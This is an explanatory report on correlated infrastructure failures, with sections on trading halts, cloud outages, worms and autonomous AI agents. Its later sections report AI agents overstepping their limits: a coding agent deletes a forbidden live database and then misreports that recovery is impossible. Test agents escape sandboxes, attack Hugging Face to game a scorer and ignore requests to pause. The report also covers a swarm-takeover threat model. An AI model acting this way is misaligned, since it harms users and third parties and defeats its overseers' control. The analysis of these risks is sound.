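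Trading in US stocks now pauses automatically after sharp price moves. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, which for most large companies is 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index from the previous close stops the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Whole-market pauses happened four times in March 2020. Brokers must also check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange, which should catch a repeat of Knight's mistake.

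A pause in trading gives people time to find a fault or decide that prices are too low. It works less well when it makes other prices harder to calculate. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

### When trading agents think alike

Regulators worry that AI could make trading programs more alike than they were in 2010. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same models or data might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed similar behaviour across markets among AI's risks and noted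 that authorities have little data to monitor it. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

As with a shop's two network connections, the danger depends on whether failures are correlated. Suppose 100 firms each use a program that misreads the news and sells on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, about one firm sells by mistake on a typical day, which has little effect on the market. If all 100 programs rely on the same model and make the same error, all the firms sell at once on two or three days a year.

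Real firms would fall somewhere in between, because they give their programs different instructions, data and loss limits. The warnings are also about a possible crash, not one that AI agents have already caused. But a firm that tests its own agent won't discover that its competitors' agents do the same thing, so only a regulator or an exchange could test for that.

### AI agents in customers' accounts

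In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks were finding outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Most had logged in with usernames and passwords that customers had given them, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Some appeared to do more than customers had asked; one phoned a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder.

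The banks called this activity unauthorized, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected. He argued that a customer who shares a password may be breaking the bank's rules, but that the agent is not carrying out a cyberattack. His distinction is sound, because an agent that pays a bill at its operator's request is doing what it was authorized to do, even if the bank never agreed to let it in. The agent that made the unrequested complaint was rogue, though fairly harmless. But a bank sees the same password in both cases and cannot tell what the customer asked for.

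Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money. The number of access attempts also seems small. Rick Wurster, the head of the broker Charles Schwab, put the weekly number of blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties", according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, though that counts only the agents Schwab recognized. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its systems but started blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan is restricting them too.

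Several institutions prefer to give agents read-only access. Citigroup lets approved services read account information but not move money, and Schwab is building a similar connection. This would prevent an unwanted transfer, provided customers stop sharing their passwords. If an agent still makes one, it is unclear whether the customer, the bank or the agent's maker should bear the loss.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, and Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* suggests that this could speed up the loss of deposits. Suppose a bank has 10 million customers with $5,000 each in idle cash. When a competitor raises its rate, $1 billion could leave if 2% of customers use such an agent, and $25 billion could leave, perhaps in a single morning, if half do. People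 can already move money that fast without AI, as customers of Silicon Valley Bank showed when they tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. But they were afraid of losing their savings, whereas agents might move money for an extra half a percentage point of interest.

The money would go to a bank that could lend it back, unlike the reserves stuck at Bank A in the earlier example. But the bank that lost the money would have to pay more to borrow it, and arrange the loan before its own payments fell due that day.

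## Finding the components that many sectors share

A grocer, a pharmacy, a bus company and a bank can each trace their own inputs carefully and still miss a weakness they share, because none of them sees the others' records. An assessor can find it by comparing the records. The four services below are hypothetical.

| | Grocer | Pharmacy | Bus company | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main software | Till firm | Prescription firm | Rostering firm | Written in-house |
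| Where it runs | Cloud region 1 | Cloud region 1 | Cloud region 3 | Own building |
| Staff login | Login firm A | Login firm A | Login firm B | Login firm B |
| Where the login runs | Cloud region 2 | Cloud region 2 | Cloud region 2 | Cloud region 2 |

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area. If region 2 fails, staff at all four services are locked out, including those at the bank, even though it runs its own software in its own building. None of the four has a contract with the region's owner, so a list of their direct suppliers would not include the owner.

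To fill in such a table, the assessor records the exact product and region behind each input, asks each supplier what it relies on, and repeats this with those suppliers for as long as anyone can answer. The assessor then crosses out one component at a time and counts how many services would fall below their minimum level of service even with their fallbacks. Some suppliers will refuse to answer, but public internet records often show who hosts a company's website. Past outages can also reveal shared components, because two services that stopped during the same cloud failure probably have one in common.

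The chain of dependence can be long enough that a shop loses its website because of a flaw in software it does not use itself. RUSI's *Mass Criticality*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank, describes a failure that began with React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. A serious flaw in React led Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, to rush out a protective change on 5 December 2025. The change triggered a hidden bug in Cloudflare's own software and affected about 28% of its traffic, including that of the shopping platform Shopify.

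### The usual ones

Most assessments will turn up some of these eight components.

| Component | What stops without it | How two suppliers can both rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms network | Card payments, calls, remote repairs | Two brands rent the same fibre or mast |
| Electricity | Everything, once batteries run out | Two data centres draw on one substation |
| Cloud region | All software that runs only there | Two software firms rent space in it |
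| Naming (DNS) | Finding a server by its name | One company manages both firms' names |
| Content delivery | Websites and apps, even if the servers behind them work | Both firms' sites sit behind one delivery network |
| Login | Staff access to working programs | The backup program uses the same login |
| Security software | Any computer it crashes | Main and backup computers both run it |
| Open-source code | Often nothing, until a flaw forces everyone to patch at once | Competing products contain the same free code |

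Content delivery networks keep copies of web pages on servers near users and pass on requests for everything else. A configuration error disabled Microsoft's network for eight hours in October 2025, affecting Alaska Airlines, the websites of Heathrow airport and the bank NatWest, and the Scottish Parliament, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. An assessor who studied only aviation or only banking would have found at most that one sector's dependence on the network, and not that other sectors shared it.

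### When the second supplier adds nothing

Suppose a pharmacy pays two companies for prescription software so that one can replace the other. Each company's own faults put it out of action 0.9% of the time. Both also run in the same cloud region, which is down 0.1% of the time. Each company is then unavailable about 1% of the time, and the chance that both are down is

0.1% + 99.9% × (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

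A pharmacy that didn't know about the region would multiply 1% by 1% and expect 0.01%, which is one-eleventh of the true figure. A third or fourth company in the same region would barely help, because the total can't fall below the region's own 0.1%. The second company protects the pharmacy against the first company's mistakes, but not against a failure of the region.

A site with separate supplies can also end up depending on just one of them. Google's data centre in London had two power feeds, but in October 2026 engineers had switched one off for repairs when an unrelated cable fault occurred, according to *Incidents in the news* on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the resulting power failure affected 38 Google services and disrupted British banking apps, including those of Revolut and Lloyds.

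### CrowdStrike: one update, 8.5 million computers

Security software has to start early and run deep inside the operating system to catch malicious programs, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update with 21 input fields, but CrowdStrike's program expected 20. According to the company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the mismatch made the program read memory outside its allotted area, which crashed Windows.

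Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. If those computers had been scattered at random, an organization with 1,000 computers would have lost about ten and carried on working. But organizations usually install one security program on all their computers, so a CrowdStrike customer could lose most of them at once. CrowdStrike's customers also included many companies that run critical services, such as airlines, banks and hospitals, while home computers were unlikely to have the program.

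CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. Many crashed on every restart before they could download a fix. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, this also required a long recovery key, and some organizations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

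At 15 minutes per computer, an organization with 10,000 crashed machines and 20 technicians would need 125 hours from each technician, or about three working weeks. Many organizations found quicker methods or more people. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

### Rogers: a network that took payments and emergency calls with it

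Early on 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its mobile and internet services across the country, cutting off more than 12 million customers, many of them for about a day. Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, traced it to a planned upgrade. Staff removed a filter that had limited how much routing information reached the routers at the centre of the network. Those routers then received more than they could process and crashed. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services on the same central network, so customers who bought both from Rogers lost them at the same time.

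Rogers also used that network to manage its own equipment. When it failed, engineers could not reach the broken routers remotely, and they waited about 14 hours for the error logs that showed what had happened. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but its method lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. The American air traffic contractor's 68 trouble-free router installations were similarly weak evidence of safety.

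Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, depended on Rogers for its connections, so debit payments failed even in shops that used a different internet provider. A shop could not have prevented this by buying a second broadband line. Interac later said it would add another network supplier.

Emergency calls failed because Rogers' masts were still transmitting. A mobile phone that finds no signal from its own network can normally call emergency services through a competitor's, but many phones stayed connected to Rogers, which could not complete the call. If the masts had stopped transmitting, those phones could normally have used another network.

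### Microsoft: an old defect and a busy Thursday

Microsoft's email service went down worldwide on 12 November 2026 for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The outage forced some British hospitals to cancel operations and use paper records. British police forces could not receive crime reports online, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

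The defect dated from July, when Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that pass users' connections to its services. Under certain loads, parts of an internal process competed for the same resource until the server froze. According to the company's explanation, reprinted in Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026), nobody noticed for more than three months because the laboratory tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer ones.

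Microsoft keeps two gateway systems so that services can switch between them. About 15 hours before the outage, the messaging service Teams switched to the gateway that email also used. An unrelated problem had already taken nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of service. When American usage peaked, servers began to freeze, and the traffic system moved their users to servers that still worked.

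As a simplified example, suppose 86 of 100 servers are running and share 7,700 units of traffic, and each server freezes above 90 units. Each carries 89.5 units, just under the limit. If one fails, the other 85 must carry 90.6 units each, which puts them all over the limit. In the real outage, internal barriers that should have kept the problem in one region also failed. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America only.

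The failure spread as a cascade inside Microsoft, but for the hospitals and police forces that lost email, it was a common cause. Switching Teams from one gateway to the other as a fallback helped overload the second gateway. Teams recovered early because it could later leave the faulty gateway, which email could not do. Servers that came back froze again under the waiting traffic, so engineers had to take them out of service in groups, restart them, install a correction and restart them again. Delayed messages waited in a queue, and Microsoft found no permanent loss of business email.

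### Were the November outages connected?

Surfing Complexity lists nine outages that occurred over six days, starting with Microsoft's. The causes below come from that list, except for Workday's explanation, which comes from Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

| November 2026 | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft | Defect from July, exposed by extra traffic |
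| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | New router flooded the network |
| 13 | Workday (personnel software) | Test of a backup site altered live data |
| 13 | Anthropic (AI) | No detail published |
| 16 | United Airlines | No detail published |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patch |
| 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 | Marriott (hotels) | No detail published |

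American officials denied that an attack was responsible. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics researcher at Purdue University, objected in the Los Angeles Times that companies were ruling out an attack while admitting they didn't know the cause. His criticism was fair in the first hours. Microsoft has since published a detailed explanation that doesn't involve an attacker, but United and Marriott have not.

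Outages can have a common cause without an attack. Senator Mark Warner theorized that one such cause is the rush to fix flaws found with AI. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Clayton partly agreed, attributing the NSA's outage to patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP that researchers had found with AI the month before. In TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026), Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt says that security teams no longer have time to test updates and introduce them gradually. Cloudflare's failure in December 2025 shows that a rushed security fix can cause a large outage.

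But the theory fits the two largest November outages poorly. Microsoft rolled out its July fix over several weeks, and the air traffic contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. Of the nine outages, published reports explicitly tie only the NSA's to security patching. JPMorgan's release and Apple's update might also have involved security patching, but Apple has not said what its update was for. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News she was "fairly confident" that hurried fixes were the main cause, while Vasant Dhar of New York University complained that nobody had fully explained anything. The evidence better supports Dhar's caution. Regulators could test the theory by asking each organization for its log of software changes and checking whether emergency security fixes failed more often than ordinary ones.

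### How improbable was the coincidence?

T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called it "statistically improbable" that the outages were pure coincidence, and Senator Josh Hawley said it would be the greatest coincidence in history. Whether they are right depends on how many comparable outages happen in an ordinary week.

If outages are independent and happen at an average rate of λ per week, the chance of six or more in a given week is

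p = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

If p is the chance that this happens in a given week, the chance that it happens at least once in 52 weeks is 1 − (1 − p)⁵². With an average of one outage a week, p is 0.06%, and the chance over a year is about 3%. With two a week, p is 1.7%, and the chance over a year is about 58%.

Those figures use fixed weeks, but the November outages ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, so a Monday-to-Sunday count would have split them into groups of four and five. Because people chose the seven days after noticing the outages, the last column below, which is approximate, is a fairer test.

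| Average outages per week | Six or more in one of 52 fixed weeks | Six or more in any seven days of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 56% |
| 2 | 58% | 92% |

Published counts give very different base rates because they use different thresholds. Financial Express cites a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, or 0.4 a week. The tracker leaves out airlines, banks, hotels and government networks, which account for most of the November list, so its low rate doesn't show that November was extraordinary. Network World's *2026 network outage report and internet health check* (2026) gives 587 network outages worldwide in one July week, many of which few people would have noticed. No published count uses the same standard as the November list, so nobody can say which row of the table applies.

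People also count more outages when they are watching for them. Once they were watching, Protos' *LIVE* (2026) added an hour-long fault on the National Weather Service's website to the series. Suppose a strict standard finds an average of two outages in an ordinary week and a looser one finds four. If November's nine outages are compared with the strict average, the chance of at least one fixed week that bad in a year is about 1%. With the looser average, it is 67%. An analyst has to apply the same standard to the ordinary weeks and the unusual one.

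The table's other weak assumption is that outages are independent. Companies release software mainly on working days and often avoid changes before holidays, so outages bunch together even without a shared fault. Some companies may also share a supplier. Both factors make a cluster more likely than the table suggests, so a tiny probability in the table would be evidence against independence, but not evidence of an attack or of any particular shared cause.

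Rob Karas of the US cybersecurity agency CISA compared the week with the previous 52 and found that outages were up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). But the researcher Rohit Krishnan found that it was probably the worst run of technology outages in 13 years, TechRadar reports. Both could be right if the number of outages was nearly normal but a few were very large.

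User complaints fit that explanation. UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week* says the American total was four times the usual number, which implies about 1.6 million reports in a normal week. Microsoft's outage produced nearly 3.9 million of the reports, and the remaining 2.5 million are only about 1.6 times a normal week's total. Mark Giles of Ookla, which owns the complaints site Downdetector, thought coincidence was the more likely explanation but stressed that complaints don't reveal causes.

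### Fewer failures, but larger ones

The cluster is weak evidence of a common cause, but the Microsoft outage alone shows how much can depend on one company. According to ITPro, Amazon had about 30% of the cloud market in October 2025 and Microsoft had 20%. Microsoft also has more than 450 million paid commercial seats for its office software. Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* adds that EU financial regulators and the UK Treasury have named the company a critical technology provider to their financial sectors.

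Market share is only a rough measure of the danger. CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of Windows computers, while a cloud company with 30% of the market may spread its customers over dozens of regions that rarely fail together. An assessor learns more by counting the essential services that would fall below their minimum level of service if the component failed.

Defenders of large providers argue that their services fail less often than the systems they replaced. A hospital's own email server may sit in a cupboard, maintained by one part-time technician, and the French refrigeration attack showed how long small owners can leave old equipment exposed. Suppose 100 hospitals run their own email and each loses it for 40 hours a year, at unrelated times. Together they lose 4,000 hours. If they all move to a shared provider that fails for 10 hours a year, the total falls to 1,000.

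With separate servers, however, fewer than one hospital on average is without email at any moment, and its neighbours can take urgent referrals. With the shared provider, all 100 lose email together for 10 hours. The shared service is still better if the harm from 100 simultaneous failures is no more than four times the harm from 100 separate ones. The shared service is probably better for routine email, but it may not be for ambulance dispatch or blood test results, because the usual fallback for those is help from somewhere that still works.

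The evidence that large providers are more reliable is encouraging but indirect. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) finds that outages per data centre have fallen for five years running, although the improvement has slowed. Giles says major disruptions, which Ookla defines as more than 50,000 American complaints about one company in a day, have generally become rarer since 2022. Neither source compares cloud services with the office servers they replaced. The rate per data centre also doesn't account for how many customers each centre serves, so outages could become rarer while the typical outage affects more people.

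An organization can keep a large provider and still reduce the shared risk. Tuncdogan recommends using different products at different levels, such as a backup on another cloud platform or operating system. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed Windows computers but did not affect those running Linux. A separate problem with CrowdStrike's software had crashed some Linux servers earlier that year, but not Windows computers. A hospital with copies of its patient lists on both a Windows and a Linux computer could have read them on both occasions, as long as staff could log in to each computer without the other.

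## Kinds of autonomous software that could cause a disruption

Many of the outages in the last section began with a change that people made or approved, such as Rogers staff removing a filter. Autonomous software can keep making changes after the first mistake, so an assessor has to ask what it will do next as well as what it has already broken. The answer depends on how fast it acts, how many systems it can reach, whether it survives a restart, whether it changes its methods when defenders respond, and who can stop it.

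### Amazon's missing address

On the night of 19 October 2025, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia. Many customers and many of Amazon's own services rely on it. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a blank entry for DynamoDB in the DNS directory.

Amazon uses software to update that entry because the addresses in it change constantly. One program writes plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of another program publish the plans, so that publishing continues if one copy breaks. Each copy checks that its plan is newer than the published one, but only once, before it starts publishing.

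Amazon's report describes the following sequence, though the plan numbers here are invented. Copy A checked plan 10 and began to publish it, but was delayed. Copy B meanwhile published plan 20. Copy A then finished and, because its check was out of date, replaced plan 20 with plan 10. Copy B next ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including plan 10, which removed every address. None of the copies could repair the blank entry, so engineers had to do it by hand. Running extra copies protected Amazon if one stopped, but it also allowed a slow copy to undo another's work.

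Engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption lasted almost 12 hours more because other automatic processes could not catch up. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to renew its links with so many of them at once that the renewals expired before it could finish, and it queued them again. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, and its engineers had to limit new requests and restart the program in stages. Later, a program that tests equipment took healthy machines out of service because it tested new servers before their network connections were ready. Engineers switched off the automatic removal.

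The outage disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Amazon's support site had a fallback in case account records failed to load, but the records system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. As with MediMap's altered patient records, wrong data did more harm than missing data would have.

Malfunctioning automation can act very quickly, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading showed. But once engineers identify the program responsible, they can usually stop it because their company owns it. Amazon, for example, switched off its publishing software worldwide while it worked on a fix.

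### Coding agents with too much access

AI agents that write software can damage live systems too. In July 2025, the American investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, after he had told it to make no more changes without his approval. It then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The agent was rogue because Lemkin had forbidden the change, even though Replit's software technically allowed it to delete the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

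A disputed case at Amazon came closer to affecting shared infrastructure. The *Financial Times* reported that in December 2025 engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and that it deleted and rebuilt the environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions and denied that AI was the cause. Whichever account is right, the remedy is the same as in Lemkin's case. Withholding permission to delete a live system protects it even if an agent misreads its instructions.

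### Three worms

A worm spreads to computers that the person who released it has no permission to use. Each new copy searches for more computers to infect, so the worm spreads faster as the number of copies rises. If that number doubles every *d* seconds, one copy becomes 2^(t/d) copies after *t* seconds.

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software and fitted into a single message of 376 bytes, about the size of 60 words of plain text. It reached at least 75,000 computers. At its initial rate, that would take

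8.5 × log₂(75,000) ≈ 138 seconds

The worm took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable computers, longer than its early growth rate implied, because its copies clogged the network and increasingly hit machines that were already infected. That was still too fast for people to organize a response. If the worm had doubled once an hour, the same growth would have taken 16 hours, and many owners could have disconnected their computers before it reached them.

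The Slammer worm generated traffic that stopped many of Bank of America's cash machines and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper, even though it carried no instructions to destroy anything. Network operators stopped the spread by blocking the type of message that carried the worm. Restarting a computer removed it, but the computer could be infected again unless the owner had installed a fix that Microsoft had published six months before the outbreak.

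The Morris worm of November 1988 was more disruptive than you would expect from its code. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote it to spread quietly. A new copy usually shut down if it found another on the same computer, but one time in seven it kept running. Copies piled up until machines were too slow to use. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, although that figure is little better than a guess. Researchers analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within a couple of days. During the first night, a friend of Morris posted instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed his message for more than a day.

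NotPetya was built to destroy data. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. In June 2017, intruders hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use to file taxes. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Inside a company, NotPetya spread through a Windows flaw and through passwords it found in computers' memory, so it could spread from one unpatched machine to patched ones. It looked for new targets mainly on the private networks it had already entered, and it stopped when it ran out of computers there or when staff unplugged them. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

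None of these worms could change its method after release. Once defenders had found a block that worked, it kept working.

### How Maersk lost its network and rebuilt it

The Danish company Maersk had nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity when the NotPetya worm infected its network. According to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, the worm entered through a single computer in Odesa, where a finance manager had asked for the accounting software M.E.Doc. Screens went black across the Copenhagen headquarters, and employees ran into meeting rooms to tell colleagues to unplug their machines. Disconnecting the whole company took more than two hours, far longer than the worm took to spread.

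Maersk's ships could still sail because NotPetya did not reach their onboard computers. But 17 of its 76 port terminals were disrupted because they had lost the software that listed each ship's containers. Gates stopped working, and at Elizabeth in New Jersey the queue of lorries stretched for miles. Customers could not book online, so staff took orders through personal email accounts, WhatsApp messages and spreadsheets.

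Maersk had three- to seven-day-old backups of most of its servers, but no backups of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what. It ran about 150 of them around the world, and each copied the others' data so that any one could replace another. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once, although they ran the same software on the same network.

Staff found only one surviving server, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, and none of the local staff had a British visa. One employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to London. Staff at the recovery centre in nearby Maidenhead used it to rebuild the login system.

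In January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He also said that manual work had limited the fall in volume to 20%, an inoperability of 0.2. Greenberg found that some staff needed nearly two months to finish the software repairs. Maersk estimated its loss at $250–300 million. To recover, the company relied on a domain controller in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline, which it would not have needed if it had kept an offline copy of one.

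### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents, without being told to, escaped the sandboxes, broke into the company's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

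OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff of METR, an AI testing organization, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. They misjudged the scorer, according to OpenAI, and the attack did not improve their scores.

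The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to high-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private collections of source code and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. The known damage at Hugging Face was mainly a loss of confidentiality, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. The outage that OpenAI describes happened earlier, on its own systems. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to an internal service for downloading software that it stopped working.

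OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert that led to a shutdown came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Responders in June had the evidence but underestimated it, so a faster alarm would not have been enough.

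The agents adapted in a way that none of the worms in the earlier examples could. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the software service, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. However, they worked together inefficiently, and some blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

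Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was at its height. METR found that it wound down when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the related models by 23 July, then found another version of one still running on 29 July. OpenAI could shut the models down because they ran on computers it controlled.

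The evidence has gaps. METR's team spent six days on site and relied on AI agents it called "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The team did not investigate the extent of the security damage, so the figures for servers and stolen data come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident was perceived.

### ARTEX and the people who direct it

ARTEX connects AI models to hacking tools. A developer released it for free in July 2026, supposedly for authorized security tests. A person chooses the target, and AI agents then carry out much of the intrusion. Agents used this way by a criminal are autonomous but not rogue, because they do what their operator wants.

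The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, since at least August against organizations in finance, energy, health care, telecommunications and other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The tool often succeeds against neglected systems such as supplier websites and old services. Its activity on a network is easy to notice, but it works so fast that defenders have little time to react.

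Some coverage overstates how many organizations attackers have breached with ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. In one campaign against customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup provider, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' accounts. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says they gained access to all of them, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the number refers to attempts. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organizations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7% of those targeted, though Huntress may not have found every victim.

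The known attacks were mostly thefts of data and passwords, not attempts to stop a service. People chose the victims, as they did in the French refrigeration attack. ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw software once others have copied it. Its developer removed the original on 8 October, but a month later researchers could still see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet.

### What agents can do in tests

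The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests agents' abilities under more controlled conditions than real incidents provide. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a simulated company network to break into. The exercise has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

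The simulated company had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A well-defended bank would be harder to enter. But OpenAI had monitoring and responders, and its agents still spent weeks in systems they should not have reached. Stronger models have come out since April, so the result is not a good measure of the most that current models can do.

The institute has also tested the skills an agent would need to copy itself, including acquiring money and computing power, obtaining a model's files, and setting up a copy that lasts. In April 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks with ten tries at each, but it struggled to pass identity checks and set up durable copies. By the end of that year, the institute reported that success rates had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

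An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of escaping in any one attempt. If escape required five skills in a row and the agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would escape in 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of attempts. Thirty independent attempts would still give it a 91% chance of escaping at least once. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because the same identity check might block them all. The tests also measure ability in simplified settings, and they don't show that an agent would try to copy itself without instructions.

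### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. He worried that a swarm more skilled than the Hugging Face attackers, with equally bad aims, could soon be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him. A botnet is a set of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

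He gave a period of 6–12 months, which runs from March to September 2027. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, shortened this to "within half a year". Amodei was also describing what a swarm might be able to do, and AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026) sensibly reads the essay as a risk scenario, not a firm prediction. Such a swarm would need:

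- access to a very large number of computers
- computing power to run its agents
- persistence after defenders respond
- a reason to disrupt services, if the result is to be an outage

The evidence for access is the strongest. The Hugging Face attackers found unreported flaws and collected passwords that people had left exposed online. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that unnamed cybersecurity experts doubt a full takeover because the internet's infrastructure is so fragmented. Fragmentation is a good reason to doubt a takeover of the entire internet but a weaker reason to doubt a large outage, because an attacker can target a component that many services share. In October 2016, attackers used a botnet called Mirai to overwhelm the DNS company Dyn with traffic from about 100,000 hijacked devices, by Dyn's estimate, which made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach for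 much of a day.

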